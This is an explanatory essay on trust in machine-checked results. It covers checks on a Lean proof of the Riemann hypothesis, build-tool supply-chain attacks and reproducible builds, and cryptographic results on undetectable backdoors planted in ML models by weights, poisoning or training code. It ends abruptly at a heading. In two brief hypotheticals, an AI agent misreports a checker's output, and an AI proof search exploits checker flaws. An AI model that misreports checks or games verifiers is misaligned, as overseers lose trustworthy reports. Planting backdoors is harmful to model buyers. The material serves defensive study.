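On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to read in full. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Readers therefore couldn't rely on his understanding, as they usually can rely on an author's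 when a proof is long.

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. In it, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release.

A flawless proof of the wrong statement would be worthless, and no kernel can check whether a statement is the one its user meant to prove. Alpöge used a definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described more than a year earlier. Under this one-line definition, every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, must have real part ½. (The line also excludes the point 1, where the function is infinite.) People can compare this line with a textbook, although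 they also have to check Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes exactly.

Somebody could give a familiar name to a different statement somewhere in the 17 million lines, so the proved theorem might not be the Riemann Hypothesis. Volunteers therefore stated the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem was the same. An author could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib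 files in the build were identical to the official ones.

**Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?** Lean files can contain code that runs during compilation, so a malicious proof might interfere with its own checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities avoided this by running the checkers on the exported file, which is plain data. A Rust kernel called nanoda accepted the file in about 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's log. A checker called con-leche accepted the file's 1.5 million declarations in a little over three minutes. Lean's own kernel accepted all 175,187 modules one by one, but its slower run on the whole file had not finished when Sutherland updated the log that evening. An older version of con-leche had declined the proof, as a checker should when it does not support one of the definitions.

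Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that using one computer to check another's work is circular. It answers that a bug in one version of the checker's kernel is unlikely to appear in another. Knight and Leveson's result weakens that answer, because all the kernels implement the same logic and their programmers may have made mistakes in the same difficult parts. An AI system that tries millions of ideas and keeps whatever the checker accepts is also quite likely to run into any flaw in it.

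Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. These proofs are a much stronger safeguard than agreement between programs.

### What users still have to trust

Readers can accept this result without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Lean's elaborator. They still have to trust the one-line statement and the definitions behind it, the soundness of set theory, the program that exported the proof, and at least one checker, along with the compiler and computer used to run it. They have to trust the exporter because the comparison would not detect an error that changed the statement in the same way in both files.

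Thompson's problem reappears with the last item. Con-leche is built with Lean, and a proof about con-leche's source code does not protect against a compiler that mistranslates it. CompCert has the same weakness. But nanoda is written in Rust and needs a different compiler, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to get a false proof past both checkers. The two compilers might share lower-level components, and any two checkers on the same machine share its processor. An attack that got past both checkers is hard to imagine for a theorem. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of anything strange was approximately zero.

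Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the same family of models found the proof and operated some of its first checks. An agent could misreport a checker's output so that a false result was accepted. Outsiders would have caught that here, because Sutherland published the files and commands, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory could repeat the work. A company would lose that protection if it used one model both to write proofs and to report on the checks, and no outsiders repeated them.

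Wheeler's comparison requires an exact repeat of the build, which is hard to achieve for a training run. A proof checker does not, because it can check each proof independently, even if Claude produces a different one every time.

A checker needs a precise statement to check. Mathematicians had one for the Riemann hypothesis before Claude began working on it, and programmers can write one for some software, such as a compiler. Nobody has written a comparable definition of what it means for a language model to have no hidden loyalties or backdoors. Even a correct proof may not give people the understanding they wanted. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by ENTER.CO, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet.

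## Attack and rebuilding experiments on whole operating systems

Wheeler's trials each checked a single compiler. An operating system contains thousands of programs, and its developers build them with dozens of tools besides the compiler. Malka and colleagues altered one of those tools and then built a whole Linux system from clean source.

### A tampered strip in NixOS

The experiment used NixOS, a Linux distribution, which is an operating system assembled from separately written packages. Its developers keep the packages' build instructions in a collection called nixpkgs. The build couldn't start from source code alone, so it began with a bootstrap seed, a set of ready-made programs for building the system's first tools. The seed held about twenty programs, including a C compiler, a command shell and the strip utility.

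The standard NixOS build procedure runs strip on nearly every package after compilation to remove unneeded data from the finished programs. When the package contains strip itself, an older copy of strip trims the new one. The altered strip added its change to the new copy during this step, and the new copy then did the same to the next. NixOS builds strip more than once between the seed and its final set of tools, and the change survived every rebuild. The final tools no longer refer to the seed, so a record of their dependencies doesn't show where the change came from.

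Unlike Thompson's compiler, strip never reads source code, so a maintainer couldn't accidentally end the attack by rewriting the source. Strip also handles programs in every compiled language, while a C compiler can only tamper with what it compiles.

The attacker needs to replace one program in the seed, for instance by breaking into the system that publishes it or by persuading the maintainers to accept a new version. Malware on a build server could also infect everything built there, but only until somebody replaced the server. A tampered seed would produce the same infected system even on a new server.

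To measure the reach of the attack, the researchers built the NixOS graphical installer, which has 1,199 package outputs. Each altered program printed a harmless message when run. Of the 3,791 programs that could be run from the command line, 3,790 printed the message, including programs written in C, C++, Rust and Go. The only exception was Firefox, whose build instructions turn off strip, so the tampered copy of strip never ran on it. The installer's functional tests, which start a virtual machine, operate graphical applications and install NixOS from scratch, all passed. Such tests check whether programs do their jobs and can miss anything else the programs do.

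The experiment is strong evidence that one tampered utility can reach almost a whole system without breaking it, but weaker evidence about how long such an attack would last. It covered one bootstrap of one version of nixpkgs, and the researchers deliberately made the change easy to spot. Their prototype works only on ordinary PC processors and does not alter shared libraries, which are files of code that several programs load while running. Other distributions may not run strip by default.

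Tools other than strip could also carry the attack. Malka and colleagues checked nearly forty utilities used in the bootstrap against the three successor conditions. One other, patchelf, clearly meets all three because it modifies finished programs so that they can find their libraries. The copying tools install and cp may also qualify, depending on how each package uses them. Most of the rest, such as make and tar, fail the second condition because they don't rewrite finished programs in normal use.

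### Why an ordinary rebuild misses the change

If a user who suspects tampering rebuilds NixOS from the same source and the same seed, the tampered strip runs again and makes the same change, so the new system matches the old one bit for bit.

Replacing only the compiler doesn't help either. Let f be the tampered strip and g a clean one. A finished program is f(c(s, P)), where c(s, P) is the result of compiling source code s with the usual compiler P. Diverse double-compiling produces another compiler, X, which should give the same output as P if both are sound. But if c(s, X) = c(s, P), then f(c(s, X)) = f(c(s, P)). The investigator sees a match because the tampered strip processed both programs, and would see a difference only if one of them went through g instead.

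Malka and colleagues conclude that diverse double-compiling misses their attack because it varies the compiler but not the strip utility. Wheeler had already allowed for this. He suggests running the check on a different system, or widening the definition of "compiler" to cover every component under suspicion, up to all the software on the machine.

An investigator following this advice would treat strip as part of the compiler. They would build the NixOS tools on an unrelated system that has its own stripping utility, use the result to build them again, and compare that second build with the copy from NixOS. One of the two would now have gone through g and the other through f, so the files would differ.

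The objection therefore holds against a narrow version of the test but not against the method as Wheeler described it. Neither side has settled this by experiment. Malka and colleagues didn't run a wider version of the test against their altered strip program. In his trial on the small compiler tcc, Wheeler assumed that everything except the compiler and its supporting library was sound.

Widening the check would also take a lot of work. Reviewers would have to read the source of every component they included, and every component would have to be identical when built on a foreign system. Wheeler found it difficult to recreate even the GCC compiler shipped with the Fedora distribution, despite help from its maker, Red Hat. Packages in the same release may have been built with several intermediate versions of the compiler.

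A compromised operating system could also run one copy of a program and show a clean copy to anyone who inspects it. Wheeler proposes shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another machine.

### What a reproducible build checks

Most people install ready-made programs even when the source code is public. A reproducible build lets them check that the program matches its source code. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the usual definition, that anybody with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. The most common obstacles are trivial, such as a date or folder name that the build process writes into the finished file.

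Debian, a Linux distribution, records the environment in which it builds each package. An independent service recreates that environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the copy that Debian distributes. If an intruder had altered a package on Debian's build server, as happened at the company SolarWinds, the two copies would differ.

The service deliberately copies Debian's own build process, which limits what a match means. If the recorded environment included a tampered copy of the strip tool, the rebuild would use it too. Reproducible Builds, the project that develops many of these tools, runs a separate test that varies the build conditions to find causes of accidental differences. That test isn't a substitute for an independent set of tools.

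| Packages | Identical after rebuilding | Type of rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Debian "forky" (next release), 64-bit PCs | 97.2% | Recorded environment |
| Debian "forky", packages that suit any processor | 98.3% | Recorded environment |
| Debian "forky", 64-bit PCs | 95.4% | Varied conditions |
| Debian "trixie" (current release), 64-bit PCs | 95.6% | Recorded environment |
| Security updates for "trixie", 64-bit PCs | 82.7% | Recorded environment |
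| nixpkgs, snapshots from 2017 to 2023 | 69% to 91%, rising | Official environment, downloaded |

The Debian figures for recorded environments date from May 2026. The security updates did noticeably worse, but only 15 source packages accounted for the difference, so the percentage could change quickly.

In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian must ship reproducible packages. The team's software now blocks new packages from the next release if nobody can reproduce them, along with existing packages that were reproducible but no longer are. Packages that were already failing can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions. A release-team file from Debian (2026) lists one for a version of bpftune, a system-tuning tool, on ARM processors.

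The nixpkgs figures come from a much larger experiment. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) built packages 709,816 times from 17 historical snapshots. More than 99% of the builds succeeded, though not all the results were identical, and embedded dates explained about 15% of the differences. The researchers downloaded the tools for each build from the official NixOS store of ready-made packages. This made the experiment feasible, but a tampered tool in the store would have been on both sides of every comparison.

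The 91% figure is also more than three years old, but Malka and Engelen (2026) still cite it in *Lila* as showing that reproducibility is possible on this scale. Their system collects build results from independent volunteers so that users needn't depend on one organization's rebuilds. A trial version had gathered more than 150,000 reports. Debian also needs independent rebuilds. Levsen counted only five or six services providing them and asked his audience to set up more.

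Even with an impressive rate of 97%, an attacker could hide a backdoor in one of the packages that never match. One more difference there probably wouldn't attract attention, as it would in a normally reproducible package. On 64-bit PCs, 512 of forky's source packages still failed the comparison. Most of those failures presumably come from dates and folder names, but Levsen notes that there might be backdoors among them.

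*Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO* (Engelen, 2025) describes a more independent check. Engelen started with a NixOS system from 2020 and rebuilt the November 2025 minimal installer from source, almost without using the official store. The result matched the official installer, which rules out a good deal of tampering in the store. But that release still began with the old kind of ready-made seed, so a seed tampered with as in the strip experiment would probably have gone undetected. A few packages also weren't really built from source. The build of the programming language Go, for example, used executables from Go's developers.

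### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to make the seed so small that a person can check it by hand. The developers of GNU Guix, a distribution that works much like NixOS, call this a full-source bootstrap. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) reports that they built a collection of more than 22,000 packages and build steps starting from a 357-byte program.

The program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte that each pair stands for, so the text "58" becomes the single byte 58. Its source code is a list of such pairs, with comments explaining what each instruction does. A patient reader can compare the list with the program's 357 bytes directly.

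Hex0 builds a slightly more capable translator, which builds another, until the chain reaches a program that can compile a simple form of C. That program builds Mes, a small interpreter that comes with its own C compiler. Mes is used to build a modified version of tcc, which then builds GCC 2.95.3, a release old enough to be compiled this way. The developers can't build a modern GCC directly from tcc because GCC has been written partly in C++ since 2013 and needs a C++ compiler to build it.

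Full-source bootstrapping can prevent the first successor condition from being met. The seed doesn't contain a copy of strip, so nobody has to trust one before building strip from source. The build could produce a tampered strip only if strip's source code were malicious or another program had interfered.

Guix still had one such program in 2023. It ran the early steps with a ready-made copy of Guile, an interpreter for the language Scheme, of about 25 megabytes. That is more than 70,000 times the size of hex0 and far too large to check by hand, so a tampered copy could have interfered with those steps unnoticed. Janneke acknowledges the problem and describes work to remove it.

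NixOS has since followed Guix. According to the forum discussion *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, the developers merged a full-source bootstrap for PC processors into nixpkgs. They confirm in a January 2026 chat log, *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), that the old seed archives for those processors are gone. So when Malka and colleagues presented their work in October, the route they demonstrated was already closed in newer versions of nixpkgs for PCs. Builds for other processors, such as ARM, still depended on ready-made seeds, and the developers described their work to replace them as experimental.

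According to the same chat log, builders still have to trust the processor and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that carries out Nix's build instructions, and the tiny seed itself. The Rust and Go compilers also still start from prebuilt executables, so either could in principle carry Thompson's original attack. An alternative Rust compiler written in C++ could replace the executable, but it supported only Rust 1.74. Reaching the current version would have meant building about twenty compilers in succession, and each new release lengthens the chain. One developer gave this as the reason nixpkgs does not bootstrap Rust from source.

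Someone who carries out the whole bootstrap knows where the resulting tools came from. Full-source bootstrapping still needs reproducible builds, because people who download the finished packages get that benefit only if others can repeat the process and obtain identical files. If those others also use different kernels and processors, a match is evidence against tampering in the kernels or processors.

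### How far these methods reach into AI software

AI developers run their training code on Linux, usually in Python, and the Python interpreter was one of the programs that carried the marker in the strip experiment. The prototype did not modify shared libraries, so it would not have altered PyTorch's compiled core, but Malka and colleagues say this restriction simplified their research and isn't fundamental.

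Developers typically install Python packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), not from a Linux distribution. PyPI packages are much harder to reproduce than Debian's. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tested 10,449 popular releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. Macaron built 68.0% of them and oss-rebuild built 56.5%. Only 15.4% of the packages macaron rebuilt, and 19.1% of those oss-rebuild rebuilt, were identical to the published files.

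Macaron failed most often because it could not locate a package's source code, which accounted for about 42% of its failures. Oss-rebuild failed on a release of litellm, a library for connecting programs to language models, because it didn't support the build system the developers had used. These rates therefore measure how rarely outsiders can check a Python package automatically, not how many packages somebody has tampered with.

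Dietrich and White resolved many of the mismatches by relaxing the comparison. Their tool, daleq4py, applies fixed rules to remove differences known to be harmless, then compares what is left. Among rebuilds made from the same source code as the original, it accepted 60.2% of macaron's and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's. The compromise is sensible, but it makes the rules part of the trusted computing base. If a rule ignored a difference that mattered, an attacker could use it to hide a malicious change.

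Even these figures leave out the packages that matter most for AI. Neither tool rebuilds packages with compiled components, so the researchers removed 1,731 releases from their sample before they started. PyTorch and most other packages that do heavy computation have compiled components.

PyTorch's source code is public and anybody can compile it, but the version for NVIDIA chips relies on software that NVIDIA distributes as closed binaries. These include cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, cuDNN, which supplies standard neural-network operations, and ptxas, which produces the final instructions for the chips. NCCL, which moves data between chips, is open source. AMD publishes the source code for most of ROCm, its equivalent toolchain, including the compiler and the matrix libraries, but the firmware inside its chips is closed.

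Users can check that their copy of cuBLAS matches everyone else's, but without the source code they can't check what NVIDIA built it from. A tampered ptxas could alter the code of every model it processed. It could not infect its own replacement in Thompson's way, because it produces code for graphics chips but runs on the main processor itself. The ordinary compiler that NVIDIA uses to build ptxas could carry such an attack, and outsiders have no way to test for it.

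For closed software, Wheeler proposed that a government agency or another trusted organization receive the source code in confidence, carry out diverse double-compiling, and publish digital fingerprints of the executables that passed. Users would have to trust that organization, though they could ask for a second one to repeat the check.

It is easy to run a check on a different type of processor, but hard to check the processor itself. Wheeler argues that his method could in principle be extended to chips, given a reliable way to tell whether two chips are the same. He suggests that electron microscopes might help, but real chips have small defects that would cause false alarms, and contracts often forbid even a chip's designers to see parts of its final layout. A successful check would also cover only the chip examined, while the largest models train on thousands at once.

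## Mathematical limits on finding a hidden backdoor in a trained model

Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling both start from source code. A company that buys a trained model usually has to search for a backdoor using only the weights, or only the model's answers to its queries. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are infeasible to find if certain mathematical problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe.

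### The attacker and the inspector

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company is the attacker. It returns a classifier that does well on the bank's test data, and it keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

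Let h be a classifier from the honest training procedure and h̃ one from the attacker's, each answering +1 or −1. For an application x, the key gives a nearby application x′ with h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). Suppose an inspector has a test A that outputs 1 when it indicates a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, much like the length of a key. A negligible difference shrinks faster than one over any power of n, so the inspector can do barely better than guess.

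The definition has two main versions. In the weaker, black-box version, an inspector can only send inputs and look at the answers. In the stronger, white-box version, the inspector also has every weight and the training data, so a backdoor that escapes inspection is much better hidden.

### A trigger that nobody else can produce

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The signer uses a private key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether a signature is valid. The scheme is secure if nobody without the private key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages they chose.

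Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor. It divides the numbers in the input into n groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. The backdoor activates if all n results match a secret pattern. If the pattern is chosen at random, any given input activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the pattern can activate it by flipping at most n signs. However, the pattern is stored in the network, where an inspector could read it and use it.

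A signature avoids this because the classifier needs to contain only the public key. The classifier treats each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a string σ. If σ is a valid signature on w and y together, the classifier gives the answer y specifies. Otherwise it answers as h would. To get a loan approved, the attacker sets y to the approving value, signs w and y, and writes the signature into parts of the application that nobody looks at closely.

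An inspector who sends queries will see no difference between the backdoored model h̃ and the original h unless one of the queries contains a valid signature. Any efficient method of finding such a query could also forge signatures efficiently, which a secure scheme rules out. This holds even if the inspector chooses each query based on earlier answers. The construction works for any model because it adds the signature check alongside the original model and leaves that model unchanged.

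Even an inspector with the weights can't find an input that opens the backdoor. Someone who has watched the attacker use it many times can't either, because each signature is valid for only one message. But the inspector can tell that there is a backdoor, because the weights include a signature-checking routine that a loan classifier doesn't need. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes this routine as easy to discover by inspection.

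Further training may not remove the backdoor. Gradient descent changes a weight according to its effect on the output, and the signature check normally has no effect on ordinary data. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to protect a whole network by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so gradient descent leaves all the weights unchanged. A customer who tried to fine-tune that network would notice that it didn't change, so an attacker would do better to protect only the signature check.

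The proof also implies a limit on how this backdoor can spread to later models. If a developer trains a student model on the backdoored model's answers, the student can't learn the backdoor unless the attacker supplies some of the questions, because the answers are otherwise the same as those of a model without the backdoor. Thompson's compiler put its attack into every successor, whereas this attack would disappear in the next generation unless the developer reused the weights.

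### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result applies to a much simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features. It has a single hidden layer of m units. Training draws a list of random weights gᵢ and a random shift bᵢ for each unit and never changes them. It adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The classifier is

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

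where gᵢ·x means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers k, most of them zero, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π:

cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classifier's answer does too. The attacker does the rest of the training honestly, on exactly the data the customer specified.

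To detect the backdoor, an inspector has to distinguish the attacker's gᵢ from ordinary random draws. These gᵢ look like random noise in every direction except along k, where they fall into thin, evenly spaced layers. Finding that direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would help the customer only if it also covered the source of the random numbers.

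This backdoor is better hidden than the signature one but less useful to the attacker. The attacker adds the same k every time, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can find k by subtraction and use the backdoor themselves. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a more serious weakness, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the attacker's. The theorem therefore shows that tampering can be invisible in the weights, but this tampering doesn't let the attacker do anything that others can't.

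### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

Goldwasser and colleagues give a third construction, for a one-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Each construction relies on a different assumption.

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the inspector may have | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
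| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | All weights and training data | At least one of two lattice problems, GapSVP and SIVP, has no efficient quantum algorithm |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | All weights and training data | The planted clique problem has no efficient algorithm |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether the shortest distance between any two points of a lattice is below a given length or far above it, and SIVP is the problem of finding a set of short, independent steps between lattice points. The planted clique problem is to distinguish a random network from one in which somebody has secretly connected all members of a small group to one another.

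In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The conjecture was that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), apart from a constant in the exponent. This exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the conjecture, but faster than n to the power of 0.99.

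The new running time is therefore still far above polynomial. The 2022 assumptions are only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so the refutation doesn't contradict any of them. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would disprove all three assumptions, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

The new algorithms are also useless in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method and calculated how large a problem must be before the method overtakes the best older ones. Even with only as many conditions as variables, the problem would need about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

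Aggarwal, Gupta and Morolia (2025) used the conjecture in *Mind the Gap?* to derive the hardness of several lattice problems, and that argument no longer works as it stands. Brunner and colleagues show that slightly weaker versions of many such results still follow from an older conjecture. Goldwasser and colleagues assume directly that their lattice problems are hard, so they lose at most some evidence for that assumption.

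Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, but that the attack doesn't affect any system in production. The signature backdoor doesn't depend on HAWK, because secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do. The attack doesn't undermine the lattice assumption either, because it exploits HAWK's special algebraic structure, while the assumption is about lattices in general.

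Still, a particular backdoor is only as secure as the signature scheme it uses. If someone later broke that scheme, an inspector who had kept the model could forge a signature and activate the backdoor.

A more serious threat to the lattice assumption came in the summer of 2026, with a claimed fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) points to a computer-checked refutation by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, who showed that the computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9). The assumptions have survived the year but remain unproved, and AI is now helping to find attacks that human experts had missed.

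### Deeper networks and language models

The white-box theorems of 2022 cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in an ordinary trained model. Without such a formula, it is hard even to state what a backdoored model should be indistinguishable from.

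Bogdanov and colleagues extend the white-box result to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must compress the input with random weights that training never changes. The later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within some range. The attacker chooses the random weights in a way that gives them a list of numbers z they can add to an input x while leaving the output almost the same. This could let somebody disguise a forbidden image as a permitted one. In a small trial with pictures of clothing, altering a picture of an ankle boot changed the output much less than replacing it with a picture of another ankle boot.

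Clean networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The attacker differs from everyone else only in knowing one. The backdoor is therefore hard to detect even with unlimited computing power, because finding a pair by exhaustive search would not show that anybody had planted it. Still, if the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the best possible test could gain an advantage of roughly √(100/10,000), or 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It would then be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

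Language models normally train their first layer, so this theorem does not cover them. A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues covers some language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that do the same thing. The attacker converts the network into a logical circuit, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. They also note that the honest models to which the backdoored ones are compared must contain scrambled circuits too. A buyer could avoid the problem by refusing any model that contains such a circuit.

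In another 2024 construction, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits directly into a language model's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* explains that nobody without the key can efficiently trigger this backdoor, even with full access to the weights. The backdoor's presence is not provably undetectable, but an auditor without the key still can't rely on testing to reveal the harmful behavior.

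### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the user run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This stops triggers that depend on small changes to the input, if the user knows roughly how small the changes are. An attacker who expects the noise can design a trigger that withstands it, and adding enough noise to stop that trigger might ruin the model's ordinary answers.

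In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan give conditions under which removal is guaranteed to work. In a simple case, the inputs are strings of bits, and the correct answer f(x) is 1 if a certain subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For any string r,

f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r),

where ⊕ means adding bits without carrying. A user who wants f(x) can choose r at random, ask the model about x ⊕ r and r, and combine the two answers. Each question on its own is a completely random string, so an attacker who carefully prepared x gains nothing. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of r makes an error very unlikely.

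The method also works for functions made mainly of a few such odd-or-even rules, and related methods work for functions close to a linear formula or a polynomial. These methods only need to query the model, and they assume nothing about how the attacker built it. They rely on a pattern in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change. But nobody knows of a comparable pattern in good legal advice or secure code, so the theorem is of little use to someone buying a language model.

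### When a defender can recognize a trigger

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can detect a backdoor's trigger when somebody uses it. In its game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that it gives a different answer on that input but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender receives the altered function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The random choice gives the defender a chance, because the attacker can't pick the input that would be easiest to hide.

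Whether the defender can win depends on the class of functions. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defense exists. The defender can train a new function on the altered function's outputs on random inputs, then check whether the two functions differ on the suspicious input. Defense can be possible even when learning is harder, as with small decision trees. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defense works for all logical circuits of reasonable size. Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so an attacker who can write the weights directly has an advantage.

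An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the secret trigger rule affects training only through the labels on the examples, it can't be both easy to install and hard to reconstruct. If a certain number of examples is enough to teach a model the rule, a defender with that many labeled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Training can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check.

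Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the secret was based on a hard lattice problem.

This makes defending against data poisoning, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely attack, look less hopeless. But the defender needs examples of the trigger and may have none until after an incident. The theorem also covers only how to reconstruct a trigger rule and doesn't address how to discover that a model has one.

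### What a buyer can infer, and what watching the training adds

The signature theorem applies to every model, including the largest language models that companies offer only through an online service. If the provider is dishonest, a customer who can only send queries can't rule out a backdoor, however many tests the model passes. Testing can still find cruder backdoors, so audits remain worthwhile.

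A buyer who has the model's weights may be able to spot a signature check or a scrambled circuit. No theorem shows whether an attacker can hide a backdoor from that buyer in an ordinary language model without obfuscation.

Someone who can observe the training, not just the finished model, can also defend against some backdoors by making sure the company doesn't choose the random numbers. The attacks on random Fourier features and on Bogdanov and colleagues' deep networks both require control of those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, or that several servers generate them jointly, so that a single honest server is enough. Having the company commit to its own numbers before training isn't enough, because it could have tampered with them already. The company would also have to prove that it used the supplied numbers and followed the agreed procedure. With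 the methods of 2022, such a proof took considerably more computation than the training itself.

This protects a customer who only rents computing power and can specify the data and the algorithm. Most buyers of language models also depend on the developer's expertise, so the developer chooses both. A perfect record of the training would then show that the developer had used the data and algorithm it chose, but somebody would still have to check them for a backdoor.

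## Laboratory attacks through machine-learning tools and hardware

In most of those proofs, the attacker trains the model or writes its weights. An attacker who controls one of the developer's tools doesn't have to do either, because even an honest and careful developer can end up producing a backdoored model with that tool. Researchers have built such attacks for almost every stage between the training code and the chip. All are laboratory demonstrations, mostly on small models, and the researchers assume that the attacker has already delivered malicious code, a malicious model or a malicious chip to the victim. This is a fair assumption for software, since somebody hijacked one of PyTorch's dependencies in December 2022.

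### Training code that makes its own poison

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) tampered with the code that calculates the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their code created poisoned examples during training and gave the model a second goal of producing the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appeared. The code balanced the two goals so that the model became good at both. They called the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model.

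Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack used malicious code in the training source. A developer who audited the dataset would find nothing wrong, because the poisoned examples are never in it. Some of the resulting image classifiers responded to a single changed pixel, and another model switched to a hidden task that violated people's privacy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed how the attack could evade every defense known in 2020 and proposed new defenses. However, a reviewer could have read the malicious code, whereas Thompson's compiler left nothing in the source to find.

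### An extension inside the runtime

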